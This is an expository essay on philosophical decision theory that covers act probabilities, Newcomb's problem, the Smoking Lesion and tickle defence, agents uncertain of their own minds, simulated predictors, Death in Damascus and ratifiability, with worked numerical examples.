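p(c, f, a, w) = p(c) × p(f | c) × p(a | c) × p(w | a, f)

The factor p(a | c) is a probability for an act, so Spohn's principle excludes it. But any act with a parent would need such a factor. It follows that acts have no parents in the model, which Spohn calls the principle that acts are exogenous. The single distribution over everything then gives way to a separate distribution for each act:

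p_a(c, f, w) = p(c) × p(f | c) × p(w | a, f)

This is the truncated factorization. Judea Pearl, who made it well known through his work on causal graphs, reached it by imagining that an observer gains the power to intervene on the act. Spohn noted in 2012 that the two approaches lead to the same formula.

Dropping the factor can change which act is best. Suppose half the population have a one-boxer's earlier state and half a two-boxer's, people always act in line with their state, and the forecast matches the state 90% of the time. With the full product, learning that someone takes one box reveals their state and raises the probability of a full box to 0.9. With the truncated product, the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for both acts. One-boxing is then worth $500,000 and two-boxing $501,000, so two-boxing is better, as it is in CDT.

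Excluding act probabilities does not by itself yield CDT. A follower of EDT who treats conditional credences as basic can still give each act its own distribution, with a 0.9 chance of a full box for one-boxing and 0.1 for two-boxing. Spohn excludes this with a rule connecting probability with causation, which says that a variable, given its parents, is independent of everything except its effects. Since an act has no parents, anything whose probability varies with the act must be one of its effects. The figures 0.9 and 0.1 would therefore make the forecast an effect of the choice, which contradicts the story. A follower of EDT can answer that the figures describe evidence, not causes. Spohn acknowledges that the step from the principle to CDT needs a theory connecting probability with causation, and that others may contest it.

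An observer can trace a choice to the agent's beliefs and desires. Spohn leaves out the arrows from these causes to the act only in the model of the agent's own view while choosing, so he does not claim that acts lack causes. His later reflexive models restore the arrows.

### Impossible, useless or set aside

Levi's slogan could mean that an agent cannot assign probabilities to its own acts, that these probabilities would be useless to it, or that it can have them but should not let them guide its choice. Spohn's remark in 1977 that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to assign probabilities to things under one's control suggests that an agent cannot have them. Levi denies this, saying that an agent can assign them without incoherence but that they are "a useless epiphenomenon as far as deliberation is concerned". In the recent paper, Spohn agrees that nothing stops people from predicting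 their own acts. Someone who has identified the best act can predict performing it, but the prediction follows from the evaluation and adds nothing to it.

Saying that an agent should set aside its beliefs about its own choice concedes that they might otherwise change that choice. The population in the last example shows how this could happen. An agent who knows that people always act in line with their state, and who gives each state a credence of 0.5, can infer that it has an even chance of one-boxing. The truncated model omits the factor needed for that inference, but the agent may still make it.

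Huw Price attributes to Pearl the view that there is evidence about how people will choose, but that they should ignore it when choosing. Vavova, in a reply to Hájek, similarly takes the thesis to be that people should disregard such evidence while deliberating. Price himself earlier held that there is no such evidence from the agent's standpoint, because the agent's authority over its acts overrides any prediction. Hájek replies that if the agent has better information than onlookers do, it has more reason than they have to assign a credence. He reports that Price has since suggested that agents do have these credences while deliberating, but that they are "muted" and do not guide the choice. Hájek wonders what remains of a credence that no longer functions as credences usually do, but he counts the suggestion as a retreat from the original thesis.

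The claim that act probabilities are impossible also makes it hard to explain how beliefs change over time. Someone might be 50% confident at noon of ordering red wine that evening. If Levi's slogan were true, this credence would vanish when the person picked up the menu, although no evidence had removed it, and reappear after the order. While choosing, the person could not even think they were more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol.

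### What counts as an option

A model that distinguishes acts from everything else needs a way to identify the acts. *Objects of Choice* (Schwarz 2020) begins by contrasting a person who falls out of a helicopter with a walker who reaches a fork in a path. The person falling will hit the ground whatever they decide, whereas the walker's direction depends on what the walker believes and wants. Schwarz calls a decision available if some possible change in the agent's beliefs and desires would lead to it. An agent can do something, in the relevant sense, if some available decision would bring it about.

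An agent may not know every true description of what it can do. Suppose you find a bush whose berries are blueberries, but you are 90% sure they are poisonous tutsan berries. Let eating a blueberry be worth 1, eating a tutsan berry −10 and walking away 0. If "eat a blueberry" counts as an option, its expected value is 1, so you should eat, even though you will probably be poisoned given your evidence. The right option to evaluate is "eat a berry from this bush", which has an expected value of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−10) = −8.9.

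The description of an act can also leave out too much. Schwarz imagines a reward for closing your eyes unintentionally and a punishment for closing them on purpose. You have no way to make yourself close them unintentionally, so you decide to keep them open. If your eyes close, it will probably be by accident, so "I close my eyes" has a high expected value under both EDT and CDT. Yet deciding to close them would earn the punishment. Your belief that you won't choose an act therefore affects how good the act looks, even though neither formula includes your credence that you will choose it.

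Schwarz proposes that the agent must be able to make each option true through some available decision. Every result the agent could bring about must follow from choosing one of the options, and no option may entail another. These conditions leave open how much information an option should contain. Options should include nothing the agent is unsure of, but they should distinguish each available act from all the others. These demands often conflict, especially when the agent is wrong about its abilities. Someone may believe her options are A and B when they are really A and C. A theory of what is rational given her beliefs should not require her to do C, which she doesn't know she can do, or B, which she can't do.

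One response is to treat options as attempts, such as trying to cross the room, and another is to treat them as probability distributions over acts. Schwarz finds both unsatisfactory and suggests a special set of "virtual" propositions, with a different one for each decision the agent can make. These propositions do not openly describe anything, so they can't reveal a fact that the agent is unsure of.

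### Decisions from the agent's standpoint

Some writers think decisions exist only from the first-person standpoint. The LessWrong post *Perspective Based Reasoning Could Absolve CDT* gives the example of a Plinko board, an upright board of pegs through which a ball drops into one of several slots. Someone who studies the board may be able to predict the slot, but it would be absurd to say the board decides where the ball goes. The post argues that the same is true of computers and brains when someone analyses them from outside. On this view, a decision requires a causal model that leaves out the decision-maker.

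On this view, Newcomb's problem mixes two questions. If the story includes an analysis of the agent that predicts what it will take, the agent is like the board and has no decision to make. If the agent is deciding, the story can't include such an analysis, and the predictor's record has to be statistical. For example, 90% of people might take one box while the predictor always forecasts one-boxing. Taking both boxes is then clearly right. But this predictor would make the same forecast about anyone, so the post has replaced the problem with an easier one. A predictor who looks only at age and education makes the problem easier in much the same way.

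The Plinko board comparison also proves less than the post claims. Schwarz points out that artificial intelligence researchers routinely apply decision theory to machines whose behaviour they can predict from design and inputs. The board is different because its output doesn't depend on beliefs and desires. One commenter objected that the post gives up on explaining how different perspectives relate. The post's author accepts that one can ask what kind of machine would do well in Newcomb's problem, but treats the choice of machine as the designer's decision.

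Spohn holds a more moderate view, on which the choice is free in the agent's model and caused in the observer's, and both models describe the same act. Although the agent's model is the observer's model with the arrows leading to the act deleted, Spohn denies that the observer's model is more fundamental. To explain what people do, an observer needs a standard of rational choice, which people may fail to meet, and working out that standard requires reasoning about what one ought to do.

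*Prediction and Decision* (2026), a paper from the Aristotelian Society, says that predicting an act and deciding on it differ in what the agent's belief rests on. It describes a student who volunteers for a psychology experiment in which neuroscientists implant a chip that controls her thoughts. They tell her that they plan to send her for a walk at lunchtime, and she believes them. She can now predict the walk from the evidence they gave her. Deciding to go would also give her a view of her future, but one that rested on her reasons for walking. The example leaves open whether she could predict the walk and decide on it at the same time.

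## How self-knowledge changes what a choice is evidence for

An act can be evidence about what caused it. Someone who sees a stranger drink three glasses of water can infer that the stranger was thirsty. The stranger felt the thirst beforehand and learns nothing about it from drinking. Defenders of EDT use this difference to answer a common objection to their theory.

### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

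In the Smoking Lesion problem, a lesion causes cancer and smoking does not. Susan enjoys smoking and would rather smoke than abstain, whether or not she will get cancer. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, knows of nobody who thinks she should abstain. CDT recommends smoking, because abstaining would not remove the lesion. EDT seems to recommend abstaining, because smoking would be a sign that she has it.

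Suppose that 20% of people have the lesion, and that it works by making people want to smoke. The desire occurs in 90% of people with the lesion and 30% of people without it. Of those who have the desire, 80% smoke, as do 10% of those who lack it. Among 1,000 people, the numbers are:

| | Smoke | Don't smoke |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion and desire | 144 | 36 |
| Lesion, no desire | 2 | 18 |
| No lesion, but desire | 192 | 48 |
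| Neither | 56 | 504 |

An observer who knows only whether someone smokes can use the column totals. Of the 394 smokers, 146 have the lesion, so P(lesion | smokes) is 0.37. Of the 606 non-smokers, 54 have it, so P(lesion | does not smoke) is 0.09. Suppose smoking has a value of 1 and the lesion has a value of −10 because of the cancer. With the observer's probabilities, EDT gives smoking a value of 1 − 3.7 = −2.7 and abstaining a value of −0.9, so it recommends abstaining.

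But Susan knows that she wants to smoke, so only the two rows with the desire apply to her. In those rows, 144 of 336 smokers and 36 of 84 non-smokers have the lesion, which is 0.43 in both groups. Smoking is now worth −3.3 and abstaining −4.3, so EDT recommends smoking. Susan's desire is evidence that she has the lesion, but once she knows about the desire, choosing to smoke gives her no further evidence. Philosophers call this argument the tickle defence, where the "tickle" is the desire she notices.

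A fact screens off one variable from another when, once we know the fact, the first gives no further information about the second. Here the desire screens off smoking from the lesion, because 80% of people with the desire smoke whether or not they have the lesion.

The philosopher Ellery Eells defended a general version of this argument in 1982. As Spohn presents it, an agent's beliefs, desires and resulting intention are the complete cause of the act, so anything else that influences the act must do so through them. An agent who is aware of them therefore learns nothing more about a common cause from the act. By the same reasoning, a follower of EDT should take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, although Spohn disagrees with Eells about what the common cause is there.

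Neal suspects that people approve of smoking in this problem because they reason causally, and that the tickle defence is an attempt to remove causation from their reasoning afterwards. That may be how people reason, but it doesn't affect the calculation. The defence works if the lesion influences smoking only through Susan's beliefs and desires, and she knows what they are.

### Agents who don't know their own minds

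Being fairly sure of one's own desires may not be enough for EDT to recommend smoking. Suppose Susan is 90% sure that she has the desire, and assume, artificially but to keep the arithmetic simple, that smoking would be worth 1 to her either way. Smoking would raise her credence in the desire to 0.99, and abstaining would lower it to 0.67. Her credence in the lesion would then be 0.42 if she smoked and 0.30 if she abstained. The expected value of smoking is therefore −3.2 and that of abstaining is −3.0, so EDT recommends abstaining. She would have to be about 93% sure of the desire before EDT recommended smoking, and surer still if the cancer were worse.

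Isaacs and Levinstein, in *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, argue that nobody knows their own credences and utilities perfectly. A credence can be any number from 0 to 1, and nobody can tell by introspection whether theirs is 0.523924357 or 0.523924358. People also misjudge what they want. Someone who thinks they care more about losing weight than about a snack may be surprised to find themselves eating another cookie. Standard decision theories require an agent to have credences and utilities, but not to know what they are.

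In Isaacs and Levinstein's version of the problem, Susan knows that she would rather smoke than not, but is unsure whether she prefers Camels or Marlboros. Somebody offers her a Camel, and accepting it would be evidence that she prefers Camels. She is convinced that people who prefer one of the two brands are especially likely to have the condition that causes cancer, but she is unsure which brand she associates with it. In fact she prefers Camels and believes that people who prefer Camels are at greater risk. EDT uses her actual credences, which make accepting the cigarette evidence that she has the condition, so it recommends refusing. Susan can't easily work this out, because she doesn't know what her credences are.

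Isaacs and Levinstein propose "self-confident" versions of EDT and CDT. These calculate expected utility from the agent's credences conditional on its actual credences, utilities and available acts, even if the agent is unsure what these are. Given that Susan prefers Camels, accepting one gives no further evidence about her preference, so self-confident EDT recommends smoking. She can reach this conclusion without knowing her preference or beliefs, because whatever they are, holding them fixed removes the correlation, and she would rather smoke than not.

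The case for self-confident theories begins with a bet. Jane has a credence of 0.5 that it will rain, but is only 50% confident that this is her credence. A bet pays her $2 if her credence in rain is anything other than 0.5 and costs her $1 if it is 0.5. By her estimate, the bet is worth 50 cents on average, so according to a standard theory she should take it. But her credence is in fact 0.5, so she is guaranteed to lose $1 if she does. According to a self-confident theory, she should decline.

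Such a theory can give advice that makes no sense to the person who follows it. A self-confident agent would bet her life for a nickel that her credences and utilities are exactly what they are, while probably expecting to die. Isaacs and Levinstein reply that standard theories also base their advice on credences the agent may not know. They cite a theorem by I. J. Good, which implies that an agent should expect to choose at least as well using credences conditional on the truth about its own state. The theorem assumes that acts are independent of the states that matter, but in Susan's case they aren't. Isaacs and Levinstein recognise this and rely instead on the claim that acting on more accurate credences can't be worse. A follower of EDT might not accept that claim. Even if it is correct, it supports replacing standard EDT, which still tells this Susan not to smoke.

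### Where the correlation comes from

The table is based on the assumption that 20% of people with the desire don't smoke. Abram Demski objected that if everyone followed EDT, people with the lesion could not be more likely to smoke. The objection is right if they all have the same beliefs and desires, because EDT then recommends the same choice to all of them. But if their desires differ and they know what they want, everyone with the desire smokes and nobody else does. Then 180 of the 420 smokers have the lesion, compared with 20 of the 580 non-smokers, so a population of EDT agents can show the correlation.

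This doesn't revive the original objection to EDT, because each of these agents can disregard the correlation once it notices what it wants. Nobody with the desire abstains, so there are also no statistics on how often people who abstain despite the desire have the lesion. EDT would recommend abstaining only if the agents were unsure of their desires or the lesion affected something other than desire.

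Neal tries the second option. In his story, everyone wants to smoke and knows that smoking is harmless, yet smokers get more cancer. The lesion must therefore affect which decision rule people use. Arif Ahmed had called this absurd, because a lesion that causes smoking would also cause it among people who have never heard of the lesion, and EDT and CDT give those people the same advice. Neal avoids this objection by stipulating that everyone has heard of the lesion. Eells had argued that a lesion can't change the decision rule of a rational person. Neal answers that it might still affect people who are trying to be rational, since decades of argument over Newcomb's problem show that careful thinkers can keep making mistakes about decision theory. These replies show that the story is possible, though Neal admits that it is implausible.

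Suppose 20% of people have the lesion, and 90% of them use a rule that leads them to smoke, compared with 30% of everyone else. The probability of having the lesion is then 0.43 for smokers and 0.03 for abstainers. Knowing that one wants to smoke doesn't change these probabilities, because everyone wants to. With the same utilities as before, the expected utility under EDT is −3.3 for smoking and −0.3 for abstaining.

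Neal's conclusion that EDT seems to recommend abstaining follows only if the agent doesn't know which rule it uses. If the agent is certain that it uses the abstainers' rule, its credence in the lesion is 0.03 whether or not it smokes, because smoking gives it no further evidence about the lesion. Smoking is then worth 0.7 and abstaining −0.3, so EDT recommends smoking. But if every follower of EDT knew this much, they would all smoke and the correlation would disappear. Neal's story therefore works only if people are unsure of their rule or can't yet tell what it will recommend.

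Ahmed describes a similar uncertainty in a passage on the Prisoner's Dilemma that Neal quotes. Alice and her partner each decide whether to cooperate, and they share a mechanism of deliberation that involves chance. Alice may know her beliefs, her desires and every passing inclination, and still not know how her reasoning will end. She can find that out only by deciding, so her decision is evidence about what her partner will do. An agent can discount the correlation only if it knows everything through which the common cause influences its act. If the common cause influences the last step of deliberation, no agent can know all of this before it chooses.

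Neal also claims that a follower of EDT would pay a small fee to learn whether they have the lesion, and then smoke whatever the result. This depends on what paying the fee is evidence of. If paying is unrelated to the lesion, the agent's credence in having it stays at 0.2, and taking the test and then smoking is worth 1 − 2 = −1, minus the fee. Abstaining without the test is worth −0.3, so EDT recommends that instead. If only people with the abstainers' rule would pay, then paying is evidence against having the lesion. Taking the test and then smoking is then worth 0.7 minus the fee, and Neal's claim holds.

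### The observer's probabilities and the participant's

For Newcomb's problem, Neal separates the probabilities of an outside observer, P_o, from those of a participant, P_s. The observer's come from objective information, such as the record of past forecasts. With a predictor of accuracy R,

P_o(correct | one box) = P_o(correct | two boxes) = R

The participant knows many other things, which Neal calls B. These might include having hated a decision theory course or feeling an initial inclination towards one box. Neal requires that

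P_s(correct | one box and B) = P_s(correct | two boxes and B) = R

The usual calculation puts R straight into EDT's formula. Because EDT uses the participant's probabilities, this is valid only if nothing the participant knows changes the predictor's accuracy given the act.

In a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger, which Neal discusses, a game show contestant's choice gives her no evidence about the opaque box beyond what she already has. She is a graduate student in philosophy, and the predictor asked her only whether she was one. She takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. She had heard her classmates scoff at someone who took one box, so she could already infer that philosophy students usually take both and that her opaque box was empty. EDT would therefore also have recommended taking both boxes.

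Neal then describes predictors that someone could build today. They sort people into categories by such things as age, education or brain volume, and use the proportion of one-boxers in each category. Suppose 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to one in which 55% do. A predictor that always forecasts the majority choice is right about 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. To make the two figures equal, the predictor can forecast one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one. It is then right about 77% of both groups. Neal works through three examples:

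| Categories (share of population, proportion who take one box) | Highest equal accuracy |
|---|---|
| 80% at 5%; 20% at 55% | 0.770 |
| 20% at 80%; 30% at 10%; 50% at 70% | 0.707 |
| 10% at 40%; 90% at 0% | 0.941 |

These proportions are invented, so the accuracies only show what the method could achieve. To find real proportions, the predictor would have to convince a sample of people that they faced a genuine predictor of known accuracy, and then watch what they did. Shafir and Tversky came close to this in 1992 when they told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choices. No such program existed, and 65% of the participants took one box. The researchers found afterwards that a simple rule based on earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of one-boxers and 71% of two-boxers. Neal considers this an overestimate, because the researchers chose the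 rule using the same 40 people. But a much less accurate rule would be enough for EDT and CDT to disagree, since they do so at any accuracy above 0.5005.

What a participant should believe about the opaque box depends on what they know about their category, which plays the same role here as Susan's desire did in her case. In the first example, someone who knows they belong to the smaller category, and knows how the predictor treats it, is certain that the box is full. Someone with the same knowledge about the larger category puts the chance at 13.9%. In both cases, their choice gives them no further evidence about the box, so EDT recommends taking both boxes. If participants don't know their category, the opaque box is 77% likely to be full given that they take one box, and 23% likely given that they take both. EDT then recommends taking one box, which has an expected value of $770,000, compared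 with $231,000 for taking both.

Private knowledge can also weaken the connection between the choice and the forecast. In another of Neal's examples, the predictor's overall accuracy is 0.7, but the participant has a trait that only 20% of people share and should therefore estimate the accuracy at 0.56. This violates Neal's condition, yet EDT still recommends taking one box because 0.56 is above 0.5005. The two theories can therefore disagree even when the participant's estimate differs noticeably from the observer's.

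Neal thinks everyone should take both boxes when the predictor uses categories. He supports this with an "impersonal" version of the problem, in which the predictor fills every opaque box if most people would take one box, and leaves them all empty otherwise. Participants know that 80% of people make the same choice, but not which choice that is. Someone who considers themselves typical will treat their own choice as evidence of the majority's, so their expected value under EDT is $800,000 for one-boxing and $201,000 for two-boxing. But everyone's opaque box has the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers.

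For the ordinary problem, Neal argues that if you knew exactly how your upbringing, reading and relatives connected your choice with the forecast, you would take both boxes whatever the details were, so you should also take both when you don't know them. Ahmed had already answered a similar argument by John Pollock, arguing that learning the causes changes what the act is evidence of. A different act may therefore be right before and after, and ruling this out from the start assumes that EDT is wrong. This answer also blocks Neal's inference. EDT makes the same distinction between Susan and someone who doesn't know what they want. Neal's examples may persuade people who are undecided, but a convinced follower of EDT can accept every fact in them and still take one box.

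### A participant who might be a simulation

Neal doesn't think such statistics could predict choices with an accuracy such as 0.9999. Some people's choices depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks during a calculation. To foresee this, a predictor would have to simulate the participant's thoughts and surroundings in detail. Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works and not on what it is made of. On this view, the simulated participant would be conscious, and nobody facing the boxes could tell whether they were the real participant or the simulation.

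This changes what the choice can cause. If you are the real participant, taking one box instead of both costs you $1,000. If you are the simulation, your choice determines the forecast, so taking one box gets the real participant $1,000,000 more. With a credence of 0.5 in each, the causal advantage of taking one box is

0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

CDT therefore recommends one box, whatever the accuracy R. EDT also recommends it, by a margin of $999,000 × R.

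The credence of 0.5 hardly matters, because CDT recommends one box whenever your credence in being the simulation is above about 0.001. The conclusion depends more on whether the simulated participant cares about the real one. If not, the simulated participant would have no stake in the money, and CDT would again recommend both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone whose thoughts are nearly identical to the real participant's and who can't rule out being that person. Neal also accepts that if the simulation isn't conscious, you can be sure you are real, and should treat the forecast like one based on categories.

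The claim that near-perfect accuracy requires simulation is less well supported. In Neal's formula, if everyone in one category takes one box and everyone in the other takes both, the predictor is always right without simulating anyone. Neal has good reason to doubt that anyone could find such categories for human beings, but that is a claim about how people vary, and his argument does not establish it. He is also unsure whether a detailed enough simulation is possible, because quantum physics rules out an exact copy of a person and small errors could make the simulation choose differently from the person.

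Even if Neal is right about simulation, it does not follow that CDT recommends taking one box in the original problem, where the participant knows that the boxes are already full or empty. Neal recognises that a participant's uncertainty about being the simulation may break the rules of Newcomb's problem, and says that if it does, near-perfect prediction is impossible under those rules.

A predictor with an imperfect simulation might run it three times and go with the majority. Neal supposes that you take one box with probability p and expect the other versions of you to do the same. Your chance of being the real participant is now 1/4. If you are a simulation, your choice matters only when the other two simulations disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The advantage of taking one box is therefore

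−(1/4) × $1,000 + (3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000

This is zero when p is about 0.99983, where the two acts are equally good according to both EDT and CDT. Randomising with this probability earns the real participant an average of $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always taking one box. The gain comes from the rare occasions when the real participant takes both boxes after most of the simulations have taken one.

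## Choices that look worse once you expect to make them

In Newcomb's problem, CDT ranks the two acts the same way whatever the agent expects to do. In other problems, the act an agent leans towards looks worse compared with the alternative as the agent becomes surer of performing it. Philosophers call this decision instability.

### Death in Damascus

The standard example comes from Allan Gibbard and William Harper's 1978 defence of CDT. A traveller in Damascus meets Death, who tells her that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay in Damascus or go to Aleppo, and she will die if she is in the city already written in Death's appointment book. The Alignment Forum's *Death in Damascus* explains that Death has foreseen her decision and found that it leads her to a fatal accident, so he doesn't need to follow her.

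Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, analyses a version in which the journey reduces the traveller's utility. Suppose survival is worth 100, going to Aleppo subtracts 10, and Death predicts correctly 90% of the time whichever city the traveller chooses.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 100 |
| Go to Aleppo | 90 | −10 |

Let a be the traveller's credence that she will go to Aleppo. Death is there if she goes and he was right, or if she stays and he was wrong, so her credence that he is in Aleppo is 0.9a + 0.1(1 − a) = 0.1 + 0.8a. CDT then gives these values:

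U(Aleppo) = 90 × (0.9 − 0.8a) − 10 × (0.1 + 0.8a) = 80 − 80a

U(stay) = 100 × (0.1 + 0.8a) = 10 + 80a

| Credence in going (a) | Value of going | Value of staying |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 10 |
| 0.4375 | 45 | 45 |
| 1 | 0 | 90 |

Whether she is sure she will stay or sure she will go, the other act looks much better. The two acts tie only at a = 0.4375.

### Ratifiable choices

Jeffrey proposed that an agent should judge its options as it expects to judge them once it has decided. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent is certain of having chosen it. The test separates deciding on an act from performing it, so an agent that has decided on one act can still consider performing another at the last moment.

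Jeffrey hoped that requiring choices to be ratifiable would stop EDT from recommending one box in Newcomb's problem. If switching at the last minute would give no further evidence about the forecast, an agent who has decided to take one box will expect to get $1,000 more by taking both, so only two-boxing is ratifiable.

Joyce (2011), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, states the causal version of the test. An act A is causally ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

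U(A | the agent has decided on A) ≥ U(B | the agent has decided on A)

Neither of the traveller's acts is ratifiable. If she decides to go to Aleppo, going is worth 0 and staying is worth 90. If she decides to stay, staying is worth 10 and going is worth 80. A rule that permits only ratifiable acts would forbid both, although she has to do one of them.

Such a rule can also recommend a terrible act. Joyce discusses an example by Anil Gupta in which an agent can smoke a cigar, smoke a cigarette or not smoke. People inclined towards cigars would be slightly better off with cigarettes, and vice versa. Both groups would be much worse off not smoking. People inclined not to smoke would be slightly worse off if they did, so not smoking is the only ratifiable act. But an agent with a strong urge to smoke has good evidence that abstaining would turn out very badly, so it would be foolish to abstain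 just because abstaining is ratifiable.

### Deliberating in small steps

In 1990, Brian Skyrms proposed a model in which an agent changes its mind gradually. The model uses act probabilities, which Spohn and Levi would exclude. As Joyce describes it, the agent first calculates the causal expected utility of each act from its current credences. It then values its present state of mind, called the status quo, by weighting each act's utility by its credence that it will perform that act. Next, it becomes more confident that it will perform acts better than the status quo and less confident that it will perform worse ones. Since its acts are evidence about the world, it revises its other credences too, and repeats the process.

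Several updating rules fit this description. One is the Nash map, from game theory:

new p(A) = (k × p(A) + c(A)) / (k + sum of c over all acts)

Here c(A) is the amount by which A's utility exceeds the status quo, or 0 if it doesn't, and k is a positive number. A higher k means smaller steps.

Suppose the traveller starts at a = 0.5 and k is 100. Going is worth 40 and staying is worth 50, so the status quo is worth 45. Staying exceeds it by 5 and going doesn't exceed it at all. Her new credence in going is

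(100 × 0.5 + 0) / (100 + 5) ≈ 0.476

At this credence, going is worth about 41.9 and staying about 48.1. The gap has narrowed from 10 to 6.2, and the next two steps bring a to 0.463 and 0.454. If a starts at 0.2, the first two steps raise it to 0.387 and then 0.416. From either side, a approaches 0.4375, a deliberational equilibrium where the rule no longer changes her credences.

Joyce gives a different rule as an example. It multiplies each act's probability by the act's utility divided by the status quo, on a scale where the worst outcome is 0. Adding 10 to all the traveller's utilities puts them on this scale. From a = 0.5, the rule gives 0.5 × 50/55, or about 0.455. The step is larger, but the equilibrium is the same.

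At equilibrium, CDT values each act at 45, but the traveller should expect only about 5.6. Death is right 90% of the time, so her credence that she will survive is only 0.1. Her credence that she will pay for the journey is 0.4375, so her expected payoff is 10 − 4.375. CDT gets 45 by supposing that she performs one of the acts while her credence about Death's location stays the same. The average payoff across many such travellers would be about 5.6.

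EDT avoids the instability and recommends staying, which has a value of 10, compared with 0 for going. The traveller will probably die either way, and staying saves the cost of the journey. But the tickle defence could change this recommendation. Simon Huttegger has combined the defence with Skyrms's model. As the agent deliberates, it learns about its own beliefs and desires, and its act gradually stops being evidence about the state of the world. EDT and CDT then use the same credences. In Newcomb's problem, this process always leads to two-boxing, which is better whatever the agent ends up believing about the opaque box.

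Khan shows that Death in Damascus lacks this guarantee. With the numbers used here, going is better if the traveller's final credence that Death is in Aleppo is below 0.45, and staying is better if it is above. Which side of 0.45 she ends up on can depend on how quickly the correlation disappears and how her other credences change as it does. Huttegger's method therefore needs further assumptions to reconcile the two theories in this case.

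### Indecision and randomised acts

In Skyrms's model, the agent can choose only pure acts, so, as Khan says, an agent whose deliberation stops between them is undecided. A credence of 0.4375 in going is therefore not a plan to go with that probability. To perform a randomised act, the traveller would need something like a coin or a roulette wheel and would have to act on the result.

The benefit of such a device depends on what Death can predict. If he can foresee its result with 90% accuracy, she will still die nine times in ten. If he knows only that she will toss a fair coin, she survives half the time and pays for the journey half the time, for an average payoff of 45. Joyce observed in 2009 that someone could also punish her for randomising.

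Randomising doesn't give CDT a better option either. If the device's result is independent of where Death is, the expected utility of using it lies between those of the two pure acts, and equals the higher one only when they tie. The traveller may also be able to ignore the device after seeing the result.

### Egan's counterexamples

In 2007, Andy Egan argued that unstable problems are counterexamples to CDT. One of them was the case of the would-be assassin with a brain lesion, which Joyce used to defend act probabilities. In Joyce's numerical version, killing the despot Alfred is worth 10, shooting and missing is worth −30, and not shooting is worth 0. The lesion affects 20% of people. Of those who have it, 80% shoot, and all of these shooters miss because their hands tremble. Of those who don't, 10% shoot, and all of these shooters hit.

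Your initial credence that you have the lesion is 0.2, so CDT values shooting at 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2, which is better than refraining. But two-thirds of the people who shoot have the lesion. Once you have decided to shoot, the value of shooting falls to (1/3) × 10 − (2/3) × 30, or about −16.7. If you have instead decided to refrain, your credence in the lesion falls to about 0.05, and shooting would be worth about 7.9. Neither act is ratifiable, because each looks worse than the other once you have decided on it. Egan holds that CDT recommends shooting and that most people rightly think refraining is the only rational choice.

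In another of Egan's cases, Johnny can press a button that kills all psychopaths. *No Regrets* (Arntzenius 2007) gives pressing it a value of 10 if Johnny is not a psychopath and −100 if he is, and not pressing a value of 0. Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath is 0.01, but it would be 0.9 if he pressed the button and 0 if he didn't. With his initial credence, pressing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 8.9. Once he is sure that he will press, it is worth 0.1 × 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −89.

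Johnny's initial credences imply that he is only about 1% confident of pressing, because 0.9 × 0.011 is about 0.01. Pressing therefore looks good to him only while he is nearly certain he won't do it.

### Joyce's reply

Joyce denies that CDT tells you to shoot, because you would be acting before you had taken all your evidence into account. He compares someone who shoots immediately to a blackjack player who asks for another card without looking at the face-down card she already has. The player can calculate the odds without looking, but it would be silly to bet on them when she loses nothing by looking.

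In Murder Lesion, you have overlooked your own evaluation as evidence. When you notice that shooting looks better, and you believe you are free to do what looks best, you should become more confident that you will shoot, and therefore that you have the lesion. This lowers the value of shooting. Your credences stop changing only when shooting and refraining are equally good, which requires a credence of 0.25 in the lesion, since 0.75 × 10 = 0.25 × 30.

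The reply works only if your inclination is evidence about the lesion. Joyce imagines a device in your brain that has a 0.2 probability of switching on the trembling at the moment of choice, whatever you were inclined to do. Your inclination to shoot is then no evidence about whether you will miss. CDT recommends shooting, and Joyce thinks this is correct because you are accepting a bet with favourable odds.

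When your inclination does count as evidence, Joyce says that at equilibrium you may shoot, refrain, or randomise between them in any proportion. You will regret whichever pure act you choose, because deciding on it changes your credence in the lesion. But before choosing, you don't know whether that regret would be justified. You have a 25% credence that shooting would lose 30 and a 75% credence that refraining would give up a gain of 10, so the expected loss is 7.5 either way. Joyce concludes that expected utility already includes possible regret, so an unratifiable act needs no further penalty.

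Many people still think it would be wrong to shoot. Joyce suspects that they favour the status quo, and tests this by describing the choice differently. In the new version, Alfred is about to murder ten people. Killing him would save them, but missing would lead to even worse oppression as well as the murders. The value of every outcome is 10 lower than before, so the differences between them are the same, yet some people no longer feel comfortable not shooting.

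Status quo bias can't explain the whole objection, because the objection becomes stronger as the correlation does. If nearly everyone who shoots has the lesion and nearly everyone who refrains lacks it, shooters will average close to −30 while people who refrain get 0. Joyce replies that nearly everyone who refrains also misses a chance to kill Alfred. He thinks people find it hard to see the act as a free choice when the correlation is so strong. Someone who judges decisions by how people who make them usually fare will not accept this reply, just as one-boxers don't accept Lewis's explanation of why two-boxers are poorer.

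### What an equilibrium tells the agent to do

Arntzenius agrees that deliberation should end in equilibrium, but regards this as a change to CDT, which he makes because he thinks a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision. In equilibrium, Johnny's credence that he is a psychopath must be 1/11, since pressing is then worth (10/11) × 10 − (1/11) × 100 = 0. His credence that he will press is therefore (1/11)/0.9, or about 0.10.

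Arntzenius calls such a state a mixed decision, which consists only of credences about what one will do. He doesn't mean that Johnny should press the button with a probability of 0.10. People rarely have a randomising device, and having one would change the problem by adding new acts. Arntzenius admits that his view is odd, because decision theory then evaluates a person's credences about their acts but doesn't identify which acts are rational.

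Johnny still has to press the button or leave it alone. If he presses it, he will become confident that he is a psychopath and regret pressing it. Arntzenius's theory therefore ensures that Johnny's state of mind before he acts is free of foreseeable regret, but it doesn't ensure this for anything he then does.

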